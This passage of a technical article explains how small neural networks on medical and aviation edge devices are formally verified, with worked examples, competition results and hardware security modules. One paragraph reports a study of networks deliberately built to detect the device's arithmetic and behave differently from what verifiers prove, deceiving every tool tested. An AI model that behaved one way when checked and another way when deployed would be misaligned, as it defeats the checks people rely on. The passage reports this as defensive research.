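# Formal verification of small neural networks and hardware security modules in safety-critical edge devices

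## Small networks on embedded devices and what a proof about them is

An edge device is a computer that processes data where a sensor collects it, for instance inside a medical pump or a motor housing, instead of sending the data to a server. Many edge devices now run a small neural network, and in some of them a wrong output could injure someone. Engineers have two tools for establishing trust in such a device. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate chip, or a separate block on the main chip, that keeps cryptographic keys and helps to show that the device still runs the software its maker approved. Even with both, many errors can occur between the mathematical function that the proof covers and the physical chip that the module protects.

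### The device and its network

A microcontroller puts a processor, working memory and permanent storage on a single chip. According to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a typical microcontroller runs at several tens to a few hundred megahertz, with a few kilobytes to several hundred kilobytes of working memory (SRAM) and usually less than a megabyte of flash, which keeps the program and the network when the power is off. Many of these chips have no circuits for floating-point arithmetic. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf Tiny benchmark for such devices, puts their power draw while running a network below 50 milliwatts. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 25 watts for more powerful edge devices, single-board computers with graphics processors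 or AI accelerators.

The smallest chips fall well below those averages. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) covers the MSP430G2553, a 16-bit chip with 512 bytes of SRAM and no hardware multiplier, so software has to emulate every multiplication. At the high end, some microcontrollers have a neural accelerator, a block of circuits that does many multiplications and additions at once. In *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs*, Millar, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the same 8-bit networks on several chips with accelerators and on ordinary microcontrollers, nearly all at 100 MHz. The best all-round accelerator, the MAX78000, finished every network in under 30 milliseconds, while the ESP32, a common microcontroller without an accelerator, took up to 536 milliseconds.

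These devices run small networks. Those in the MLPerf Tiny benchmark suite typically have fewer than a million parameters (the numbers set during training), and its keyword spotter, which recognises spoken commands, has 38,600. Other networks in the suite detect whether a 96-by-96-pixel photograph contains a person or whether a machine sounds abnormal.

Errors in insulin dosing have immediate consequences. The University of Virginia tested a "Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas" in fifteen adults and suggested that a low-powered device such as an insulin pump might one day run it. The network kept glucose in the target range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the established algorithm, and used a sixth of the computation, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin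 Delivery Systems*, then tested a much smaller network, part of a system called AIDANET, in six adults with type 1 diabetes for a week. They saw no serious adverse events, though six people are too few to say much about rare ones.

Aviation is further behind. As of November 2024, commercial aircraft carried no AI components, according to Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) in *ML meets aerospace*. Their case study, ADIMA, uses two networks to identify what is plugged into an aircraft computer. It applies a range of currents and records the voltages, since LEDs of different colours give different current-voltage curves. Confusing two colours of cabin light is a nuisance, but if ADIMA mistakes some other component for an LED and the computer then drives it, the component may catch fire. The authors rate that failure catastrophic, the worst category.

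### Weighted sums, ReLUs and small integers

A network of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. In most of the networks that researchers have verified so far, that function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. One layer therefore computes

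y = ReLU(Wx + b),

where x is the list of inputs, W holds the weights and b the constants. Take a single unit with two inputs, weights 2 and −3, and constant 1. For the inputs (2, 1) the sum is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, and the unit outputs 2. For (1, 2) the sum is 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, and the unit outputs 0. Once training has fixed the weights, the whole network is a fixed function made of many such steps.

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation replaces them with small integers, most often of 8 bits, which can take only 256 values. This reduces the keyword spotter's parameters from 154 KB to about 39 KB and allows a chip without floating-point circuits to do the arithmetic. Larger safety-critical products also use quantised networks. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites the 8-bit networks in Tesla's Full Self-Driving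 chip.

Quantisation rounds every weight and intermediate value to the nearest available step, and sets values outside the range to its nearest limit. The quantised network is therefore a different function from the trained one. The two agree on most inputs but can disagree where the trained network was close to undecided. Two chips running the same quantised network may also round differently, so MLCommons allows some tolerance in its accuracy targets.

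### Testing and proving

A test runs the network on one input and checks the answer. For very small problems, it is practical to test every possible input, and if all the answers are correct, the complete run is a proof. Two 8-bit sensor readings have 65,536 combinations, which a chip that needs a millisecond per run can test in about a minute. With eight such readings, the same procedure would take about 585 million years.

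In practice engineers test a network on a sample of inputs, and the insulin network is a fair example of what such a test can show. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of trials, describes a retrospective comparison between the AIDANET network, which needs 11 Kb of storage, and the 3,500 Kb version it replaced. In 99% of cases the network's small automatic doses differed from the original's by less than 0.0317 units. When glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous, the doses did not differ. This is good evidence about the recorded data, but it puts no limit on the difference in the other 1% of cases or on what the network would do with a glucose curve that nobody has recorded.

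Formal verification asks for more. Write f for the network, X for a set of inputs and ψ for a condition on the output. The task, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) formulates it, is to decide whether

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)),

that is, whether the condition holds for every input in the set. Verifiers usually attack the question from the other side and look for an x in X that breaks the condition. If they can show that none exists, they have proved the property.

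The single unit from above is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the first input is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 1 and 2. The sum 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 is largest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, where it equals 0. This proves that the ReLU outputs 0 for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges. If the first range is extended to 1.5, the output is no longer always 0, because the input (1.5, 1) gives an output of 1.

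An invented example helps explain the vocabulary. A network controls the heater of an infant incubator. It reads the baby's skin temperature (from a probe taped to the skin), the air temperature, the humidity and the current heater power, and it outputs a new heater power as a percentage.

| Term | Meaning | In the incubator |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The precise statement to prove: a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs | "Whenever the skin reading is between 38 and 42 °C, heater power is at most 10%" |
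| Input set | The inputs that the statement covers | Every combination of the four readings in which the skin reading is between 38 and 42 °C |
| Counterexample | An input in the set for which the condition fails | Skin 38.4 °C, air 22 °C, humidity 50%, power 60%, and the network outputs 35% |
| Soundness | The verifier never reports a false property as proved | As long as that counterexample exists, the verifier does not answer "proved" |
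| Completeness | Given enough time, the verifier proves every true property | If the network never exceeds 10% on the input set, the verifier eventually answers "proved" |

An incomplete verifier can still be useful. It might prove only that heater power stays below 12% when the true maximum is 9%. If the required limit lies between those figures, the verifier returns "unknown" although the property is true, and the engineers lose time. An unsound verifier may let a dangerous incubator reach the ward. Many tools therefore keep soundness and give up completeness to gain speed. Others, as Huang and colleagues note, only search for counterexamples and prove nothing if they find none.

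The property researchers study most is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every input within a small distance of a chosen example. For ADIMA, this could mean that a small measurement error never changes the LED from red to green.

Deciding whether a neural network satisfies a property is NP-complete for the usual kinds of network and property, so no known method is fast in every case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge. Small devices have an advantage here because a microcontroller could not hold a network that large.

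### Malfunction and attack

In engineering, safety means that a device does no harm by malfunctioning, and security means that an attacker cannot make it do harm. An incubator might overheat a baby because a wire has corroded, which is a safety failure, or because somebody overwrote the network's weights through the service port, which is a security failure.

Accidents and attacks can cause the same injury, but ruling them out requires different arguments. Safety engineers can reason about accidents with probabilities. In aviation, Luettig and colleagues explain, each failure condition has a maximum permitted probability per flight hour that depends on how severe its effects are. This reasoning fails against an attacker, who will look for an input that causes a failure even if it would occur by chance only once in a trillion readings. A proof that covers every input in a set still holds when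 an attacker chooses one of those inputs, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who replaces the network.

Defence against replacement starts with a root of trust, a component that the rest of the device's security has to rely on because nothing beneath it checks it. It is often a short program that the manufacturer stores permanently in the chip. It runs first when the device powers on and checks the next piece of software before letting it start. The hardware security module (HSM) has the narrower job of storing keys and using them on request. The main processor can send it a message to sign and get back the signature, but cannot read the key. Malicious software on the main processor can therefore misuse the HSM for as long as it stays there, but it cannot copy the key and impersonate the device from elsewhere.

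These parts let a device refuse software that lacks its maker's signature (secure boot) and send another party a signed report of what it has loaded (remote attestation). Neither procedure assesses the network's quality, so if the maker signs a dangerous network, the hardware will protect it.

### The chain of assumptions

For a proof about the incubator's network to protect the baby, six things have to be true.

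1. The property is the right one.
2. The proof is correct.
3. The device computes what the engineers proved.
4. Nobody has changed it.
5. The inputs lie in the input set.
6. The property makes the whole machine safe.

Choosing the property to verify is harder than it looks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that ordinary programs come with natural requirements, such as that they should finish, but it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network until someone defines it mathematically. For example, a network that always outputs zero satisfies the incubator's specification but leaves the baby cold. The engineers can add a second property for low temperatures, and probably a third, but no verifier can establish that the list is complete.

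A programming error in the verifier can make it report "proved" for a false property. A proof can also fail to carry over to the device, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers and chips round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in the first rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A compiler that reorders a sum can thus change its result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the device's operations and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. The experiment shows that a "proved" from those tools does not guarantee the property for the deployed network, which a dishonest supplier could exploit. Because the networks were designed to deceive, it does not measure how often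 an honestly trained network would fail in this way.

The device can also depart from the proof in more ordinary ways. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) warns that a network which needs more SRAM than the chip has may fail without an error message. Millar and colleagues found that accelerators differ in the operations they support, and had to move some final steps of their networks to the CPU. A proof about the part on the accelerator would not cover those steps.

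The network's weights are data, often a few tens of kilobytes, and anyone who can write to the memory that holds them can install a different network without changing the program.

The specification limits only the power that the network requests. If the relay that switches the heater sticks closed, the heater runs at full power whatever the network requests. Strong sunlight through the plastic hood can overheat a baby even with the heater off.

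Suppose the specification is sensible, the proof is correct, the chip computes exactly the function in the proof, the signature on the weights is valid, and the relay works. The probe then comes loose and slips onto the mattress. The baby's temperature is 38.9 °C, but the probe reads 34.1 °C. The proof's input set starts at 38 °C, so the proof does not cover what the network does with this reading. The network was trained to warm a cold baby, so it raises the heater to 80%. The specification still holds, because the heater never exceeded 10% while the skin reading was above 38 °C, and an attestation report would be correct in every detail.

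## How a verifier proves a property of a network, and how large a network it can settle

A verifier has to settle a question about infinitely many inputs with a finite number of calculations. It does so by computing with ranges of values instead of single values, and by breaking the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide to decide anything. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is large enough to show each method at work:

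f = ReLU(0.85·x₁ + x₂) − 0.9·ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂).

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is f ≥ 0. The weighted sum inside the first ReLU is z₁, and the sum inside the second is z₂. A few trials suggest that the property is true, since f is 0 at (0, 0), 1.85 at (1, 1) and 0.04 at (1, 0). The margin at (1, 0) is small enough that coarse rounding could make the property false. If rounding changed the weight 0.85 to 0.80, the output there would be −0.01. The calculations below assume exact real numbers, as most verifiers do.

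### Bounds from intervals

The method that needs the least computation bounds a sum by adding the smallest possible values of its terms, then the largest. This gives a range of 0 to 1.85 for z₁ and −1 to 0.9 for z₂. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0 to 1.85 and 0 to 0.9. Since f subtracts 0.9 times the second value, it is at least 0 − 0.9 · 0.9 = −0.81.

That bound is sound but far too low to prove f ≥ 0, because interval arithmetic treats the values in a layer as if they varied independently. The bound of −0.81 combines an output of 0 from the first ReLU with an output of 0.9 from the second. The first outputs 0 only when x₁ = 0, and the second outputs 0.9 only when x₁ = 1, so no input produces both. Each further layer adds more of these impossible combinations, and in a deep network the intervals often become too wide to be useful. Some verifiers therefore use zonotopes or star sets, geometric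 shapes that represent how the values in a layer depend on the same inputs. These give tighter bounds but take longer to compute.

### A straight line above the ReLU

A verifier can also keep track of the inputs by leaving z₁ and z₂ as formulas in x₁ and x₂ for as long as possible. Only the ReLU can prevent this. If the number going into a ReLU can never be negative, the ReLU changes nothing and the verifier can delete it. If the number can never be positive, the output is always 0. Researchers call a neuron stable in either case. The first ReLU in the example is stable because z₁ is never below 0.

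The second is unstable. Its input ranges from l = −1 to u = 0.9, and the graph of the ReLU bends in between. Linear relaxation encloses the bent graph between straight lines. The lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU over the whole range joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the line below, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do.

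With these values of l and u, the upper line is 0.9(z₂ + 1)/1.9, or about 0.474·z₂ + 0.474. Because f subtracts the second ReLU, a lower bound on f needs an upper bound on that ReLU:

f ≥ 0.85·x₁ + x₂ − 0.9·(0.474·z₂ + 0.474) ≈ 0.47·x₁ + 1.43·x₂ − 0.43.

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at (0, 0), where it equals −0.43. The method has removed almost half of the error but has still not proved the property. The remaining error comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU at (0, 0), where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line is at 0.474.

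In a network with many layers, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. CROWN is a widely used algorithm that works this way. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes of the lower lines that give the tightest result. It could not improve the bound in the example, because that bound depends only on the upper line, which l and u fix completely. MathWorks classes both algorithms as incomplete in its MATLAB guide *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

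### Splitting into cases

The bend in the ReLU disappears once the verifier knows the sign of z₂, so it can treat the two signs separately.

- If z₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, and f = 0.85·x₁ + x₂. Neither term can be negative, so f ≥ 0.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs z₂, and f = 0.85·x₁ + x₂ − 0.9·(0.9·x₁ − x₂) = 0.04·x₁ + 1.9·x₂. Again neither term can be negative, so f ≥ 0.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, which completes the proof.

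Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem and stops if it is good enough. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem on that neuron's sign, and computes bounds for both halves, which are tighter because each half has one fewer bend. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ cases, so the order of splitting matters. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested one algorithm that computes quick bounds for the possible splits and then chooses the split with the tightest bounds. Another algorithm, β-CROWN, which is complete for ReLU networks, builds the sign constraints into the linear bounds so that a graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

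A verifier can also split the inputs, for instance into x₁ below and above 0.5. This works well when there are few inputs, and MathWorks uses it for a network with five. In the worked example, the network has no added constants, so halving the box around (0, 0) halves every computed value, including the error. The bound rises from −0.43 to −0.21 and then to −0.11, but it never reaches 0. Six halvings of each input would prove the slightly weaker property f ≥ −0.01. Input splitting is impractical for photographs, because even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of them once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

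A tool can skip all of this if it quickly finds a counterexample, which shows that the property is false. Most tools therefore also run an attack, which starts from random inputs and follows the slope of the network's output towards a violation. For the variant with weight 0.80, the attack would soon reach (1, 0).

### Exact encodings

Engineers can translate the network into a problem that a general-purpose solver already handles, instead of writing their own search. Two kinds of solver are common.

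A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables have to be whole numbers. For the second ReLU, let a be its output and let δ be a variable that is either 0 or 1. Four constraints then describe the ReLU exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z₂, a ≤ 0.9·δ, a ≤ z₂ + 1 − δ.

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force a to be 0, and the second allows this only when z₂ ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force a to equal z₂, which the first allows only when z₂ ≥ 0. The solver minimises 0.85·x₁ + x₂ − 0.9·a under these constraints and finds 0, so the property holds. The 0.9 and 1 in the constraints are u and −l, so a MILP solver needs good interval or linear bounds before it starts.

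MILP solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then limit a to at most 0.9(z₂ + 1)/1.9, which is the upper line from the linear relaxation, and the solver's first answer is again −0.43. The solver then branches on δ = 0 and δ = 1, the two cases from the previous proof, so on a network this small the MILP encoding and branch and bound do the same work.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for values that satisfy a logical formula made up of arithmetic statements. Engineers give the solver a description of the network and the negation of the property, f < 0. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases, either z₂ ≤ 0 and a = 0, or z₂ ≥ 0 and a = z₂. A counterexample would require 0.85·x₁ + x₂ < 0 in the first case and 0.04·x₁ + 1.9·x₂ < 0 in the second, and neither is possible with inputs between 0 and 1. The solver therefore reports that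 the formula is unsatisfiable, which means that no counterexample exists.

The SMT tool Marabou delays these either-or choices as long as possible, because many of them turn out not to matter. NeuralSAT uses another technique from logic solvers. When a combination of signs leads to a contradiction, it adds a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

### Why no method is fast on every network

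Verification is hard because ReLU networks can represent 3-SAT problems. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "p or q or not r", is true. It is NP-complete, so a method that solved it quickly in all cases would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

One ReLU can check one clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 when p and q are false and r is true, the only combination that breaks the clause above, and 0 for every other combination. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these values over all clauses, so it reaches 1 only if no clause is broken. Network inputs can also be fractions, so a second output, y₂, detects them. It is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables, and for x between 0 and 1 this expression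 is 0 at both ends and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so a verifier that could always find such an input quickly, or rule it out, would solve 3-SAT quickly.

The search for a counterexample is also no harder than other NP-complete problems. Once the sign of each ReLU's input is known, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether a counterexample with those signs exists.

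*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven tools on 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas had a solution. Three tools settled all 100. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, found a solution for all 50 formulas that had one but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. Proving a formula unsolvable means excluding every possible solution, while a search can stop at the first one it finds. The three perfect scores show that NP-completeness, which describes the worst case, does not rule out success on many particular networks.

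### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case in this field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers scored each possible manoeuvre in advance for a very large number of situations and stored the scores in a table. The table was too large for the computers on board, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it.

The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 take up roughly 2.3 megabytes in 32-bit numbers and a quarter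 of that in 8-bit numbers. A single network would fit on many microcontrollers.

Engineers could look up any entry in the table, but the networks that replaced it also produce outputs for inputs between the entries, and no test can cover all of those. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, along with ten properties for ACAS Xu. Property 6, for instance, requires the advice "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 verification problems. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish.

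In the 2025 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools settled all 186 problems, a fourth missed one, and a fifth missed three. On the first problem in the set, the tools that proved the property took between 1.4 and 18 seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of the progress since 2017, but nnenum, which was the fastest on that problem and settled all 186, ran without a graphics processor.

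The tools found a counterexample in 47 of the 186 problems, so networks trained to copy a carefully designed table violated about a quarter of the requirements that researchers wrote for them. A violation doesn't necessarily mean that the aircraft would collide, since it may be an unnecessary turn or an unexpected order of the scores.

### The yearly competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. A problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related problems form a benchmark. The organisers run all tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. In 2025 the regular track had 16 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and an extended track had 9.

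A tool received 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancelled fifteen correct answers. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. On a benchmark with twelve problems, CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, got eleven right and one wrong, which left it with −40 points and a score of 0.

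The table gives each tool's overall score in the regular track and the number of problems it settled correctly on four benchmarks. *collins-rul-cnn* contains networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, *cora* contains image classifiers, and *tllverifybench* contains artificial networks with two inputs.

| Tool | Score | acasxu (186) | collins-rul-cnn (62) | cora (180) | tllverifybench (32) |
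|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 186 | 62 | 153 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 186 | 62 | 152 | 32 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 185 | 62 | 148 | 32 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 183 | 62 | 143 | 32 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 110 | 62 | 76 | 17 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 186 | 62 | 23 | 18 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 161 | 34 | – | 32 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds and the branch and bound described above, and for smaller networks it also uses a MILP encoding. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this combination of linear bounds, splitting and graphics processors. On the *cora* networks, α,β-CROWN left 27 of 180 problems unsolved. nnenum did poorly on the same networks because it found only 4 counterexamples, compared with 131 for α,β-CROWN, although it proved nearly as many properties (19, compared with 22). Unlike these tools, SobolBox samples inputs and reports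 a property as proved if it finds no violation near the extremes, a method its developer describes as unsound.

These scores are weaker evidence of soundness than the heavy penalty suggests. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so the organisers can only detect a false proof if another tool produces a counterexample. In 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. The organisers therefore published a second ranking, which accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth.

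The two rankings sometimes differ sharply. On the 200 problems of an image benchmark, NNV reported 190 properties as proved and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 problems must have received contradictory answers. The strict ranking gave both tools full credit and put NNV first, while the tolerant one counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong and gave it 0. The rankings also differed on SoundnessBench, whose 50 problems each contain a hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these false properties as proved and CORA reported 18. Both tools received points for this under the strict ranking and penalties under the tolerant one. Only α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its developers had proposed the benchmark.

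The 2026 edition took place in July, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter check on counterexamples in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A counterexample must now lie exactly in the input set. If it violates the property only within a small tolerance, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers no longer use it to penalise a tool that claims to have proved the property. This removes an unfair penalty but lets some doubtful proofs stand.

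α,β-CROWN won again among 13 tools, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck was new, and a team at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A verifier written by an AI system can evidently compete with tools developed over years. Its ranking does not settle whether a manufacturer should rely on its proofs, because the competition can expose a false proof only when another tool finds the counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, came ninth. It took part in every benchmark, while several of the four tools ranked below it did not.

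### What makes a network hard to settle

The number of parameters is a poor guide. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did in 2025 on networks of very different sizes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| vit | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| collins-rul-cnn | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
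| cora | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| cifar100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| tllverifybench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| vggnet16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The tool settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third open for networks with about 70,000, which is less than twice the size of the keyword spotter in MLPerf Tiny. The comparison is not quite fair, because some of the properties for the huge network allow only a single pixel to change, while the small networks are vision transformers, which are more complicated and have other non-linear steps besides the ReLU. The people who proposed *vit* and *cifar100* had also removed the pictures that simple linear bounds could settle. Even so, a small network is not necessarily easy to verify.

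What matters more is how many neurons are unstable over the input set. A benchmark called ReluSplitter tests this directly. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. In the worked example, one could replace the stable value z₁ by

ReLU(z₁ − 1) − ReLU(1 − z₁) + 1,

which equals z₁ for every input. The number of unstable neurons rises from one to three, although neither the function nor the property has changed. In 2025 the benchmark mixed original and rewritten networks, some of them from ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the 220 problems and PyRAT 77.

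Wide input sets make neurons unstable because the value going into each ReLU varies more. Long chains of layers have the same effect because the errors in the bounds add up. Certified training can counteract both by computing bounds along with the ordinary outputs and adjusting the weights to keep those bounds tight. The resulting networks are usually less accurate, and although they are easier to verify, they can still be difficult. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. On the worst of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14.3%. That network classifies 85.4% of the test pictures correctly, and the tool proved 60.3% to be both correct and robust. The true figure could be as high as 74.6%, since the undecided pictures may also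 be robust.

Verifiers also perform better in competitions than in ordinary use, because developers see the benchmarks beforehand and tune their tools' settings to them. König tested eight complete verifiers with the default settings, as a typical engineer would. He checked 100 images on each of 79 image classifiers from the research literature, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

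Of 2,500 problems on ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, at least one of the five tools that run on ordinary processors settled 1,913, but all five settled only 42. For the three tools that run on graphics processors, the figures were 2,308 and 948. König concludes that the leading verifiers complement each other, so a manufacturer would benefit from running several. The type of layer can matter as much as the tool. Many image networks use max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. Only one of the five tools for ordinary processors supported max-pooling, and it settled 5 of 400 digit problems on networks that use it.

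This is fairly encouraging for edge devices. The verifier doesn't have to run on the device, so a manufacturer can spend days on a large server proving a property of a network that later runs on a chip that costs a few dollars. The competition results suggest that current tools can often settle a property in minutes if the network has a few inputs and ordinary ReLU layers. A network of the same size that processes camera images may still be too hard to verify.

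### Kinds of property

The properties in these benchmarks mostly belong to three kinds.

| Property | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | The class of x equals the class of x₀ whenever no input differs from x₀ by more than ε | A given photograph of a stop sign keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 3 of 255 brightness levels |
| Output bound | a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x in X | Heater power is at most 10% whenever the skin reading is between 38 and 42 °C |
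| Monotonicity | If x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | A hotter bearing never gets a lower wear estimate |

Collins Aerospace contributed the *collins-rul-cnn* benchmark, which contains all three kinds of property. Its robustness properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in between 2 and 16 sensor values. Its monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a recorded case, and its output bounds require the estimated lifetime to stay within a range when the sensor values stay within theirs.

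Local robustness is popular because engineers can generate a property automatically from every correctly labelled example, without considering what the network is for. An output bound requires an expert who knows which outputs would be dangerous. Monotonicity requires less precise knowledge, because an engineer may be sure that a hotter bearing is a worse sign without knowing how much worse.

Monotonicity is more awkward to verify because it compares two runs of the network. The competition's original file format could not express such a comparison, so engineers had to combine two copies of the network into one larger network. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version of the format allows several runs of the same network in one property. The 2026 competition used it for 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks.

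Proving one property of a network can make another easier to prove. In the worked example, f is 0.85·x₁ + x₂ in one case and 0.04·x₁ + 1.9·x₂ in the other. All four coefficients are positive, so f never falls when an input rises. Its minimum over the input square is therefore at the lowest corner, (0, 0), and checking that f(0, 0) = 0 is enough to prove f ≥ 0 on the whole square.

### How much of the input space a proof covers

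A proof of local robustness covers a small box of inputs around one example. Critics object that the inputs a device receives in use will almost never fall into any of these boxes. A second photograph of the same stop sign, taken from half a step to the left, differs from the first by far more than 3 brightness levels in many pixels, so even proofs around ten thousand test pictures do not cover it.

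Benchmarks that model a physical change can also be narrow. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. The movements it allows include shifts of 0.01 mm and turns of 0.00025 degrees. Proofs over such small ranges can rule out extreme sensitivity at the tested points, but they are very little evidence of how the network will perform as a robot drives through the room.

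Local robustness is easier to justify as a property to verify when the concern is an attacker, who may start from a real picture and change it as little as possible to avoid notice. The box around the picture then describes what the attacker can do. A small box also makes sense for sensor noise, provided that the engineers know how large the noise can be.

A network with few inputs can be verified over whole ranges of inputs, without test points. The ACAS Xu properties cover ranges of distances, angles and speeds, including encounters nobody has recorded. The *cersyve* benchmark goes further and requires its properties to hold for every state within the limits of a control task. Its tasks have two to six state variables, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all twelve problems, proving six properties and refuting six. The incubator from the previous section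 has only four readings, so the verifier can also check its specification without patient data.

This reply does not work for cameras and microphones. Two inequalities can describe "all skin readings between 38 and 42 °C", but nobody can define "all photographs that contain a person" in terms of pixel values. Some researchers get around this with a second network that generates pictures from a few numbers. One benchmark, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, joins the controller to a picture generator with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier can then cover a continuous range of positions. In 2025 six of the seven tools settled all 60 of the benchmark's problems.

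Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce an image of a wet taxiway at dusk, the proof doesn't cover that scene, and the verifier can't detect the omission.

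## Verifying networks that compute in small integers

Most of the proofs in the previous section assume exact real numbers, but a microcontroller running a quantised network rounds in every layer. A proof about the deployed network has to account for that rounding, which makes the usual linear methods much less effective. However, integers have an advantage over floating-point numbers, because the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

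### The arithmetic of a quantised layer

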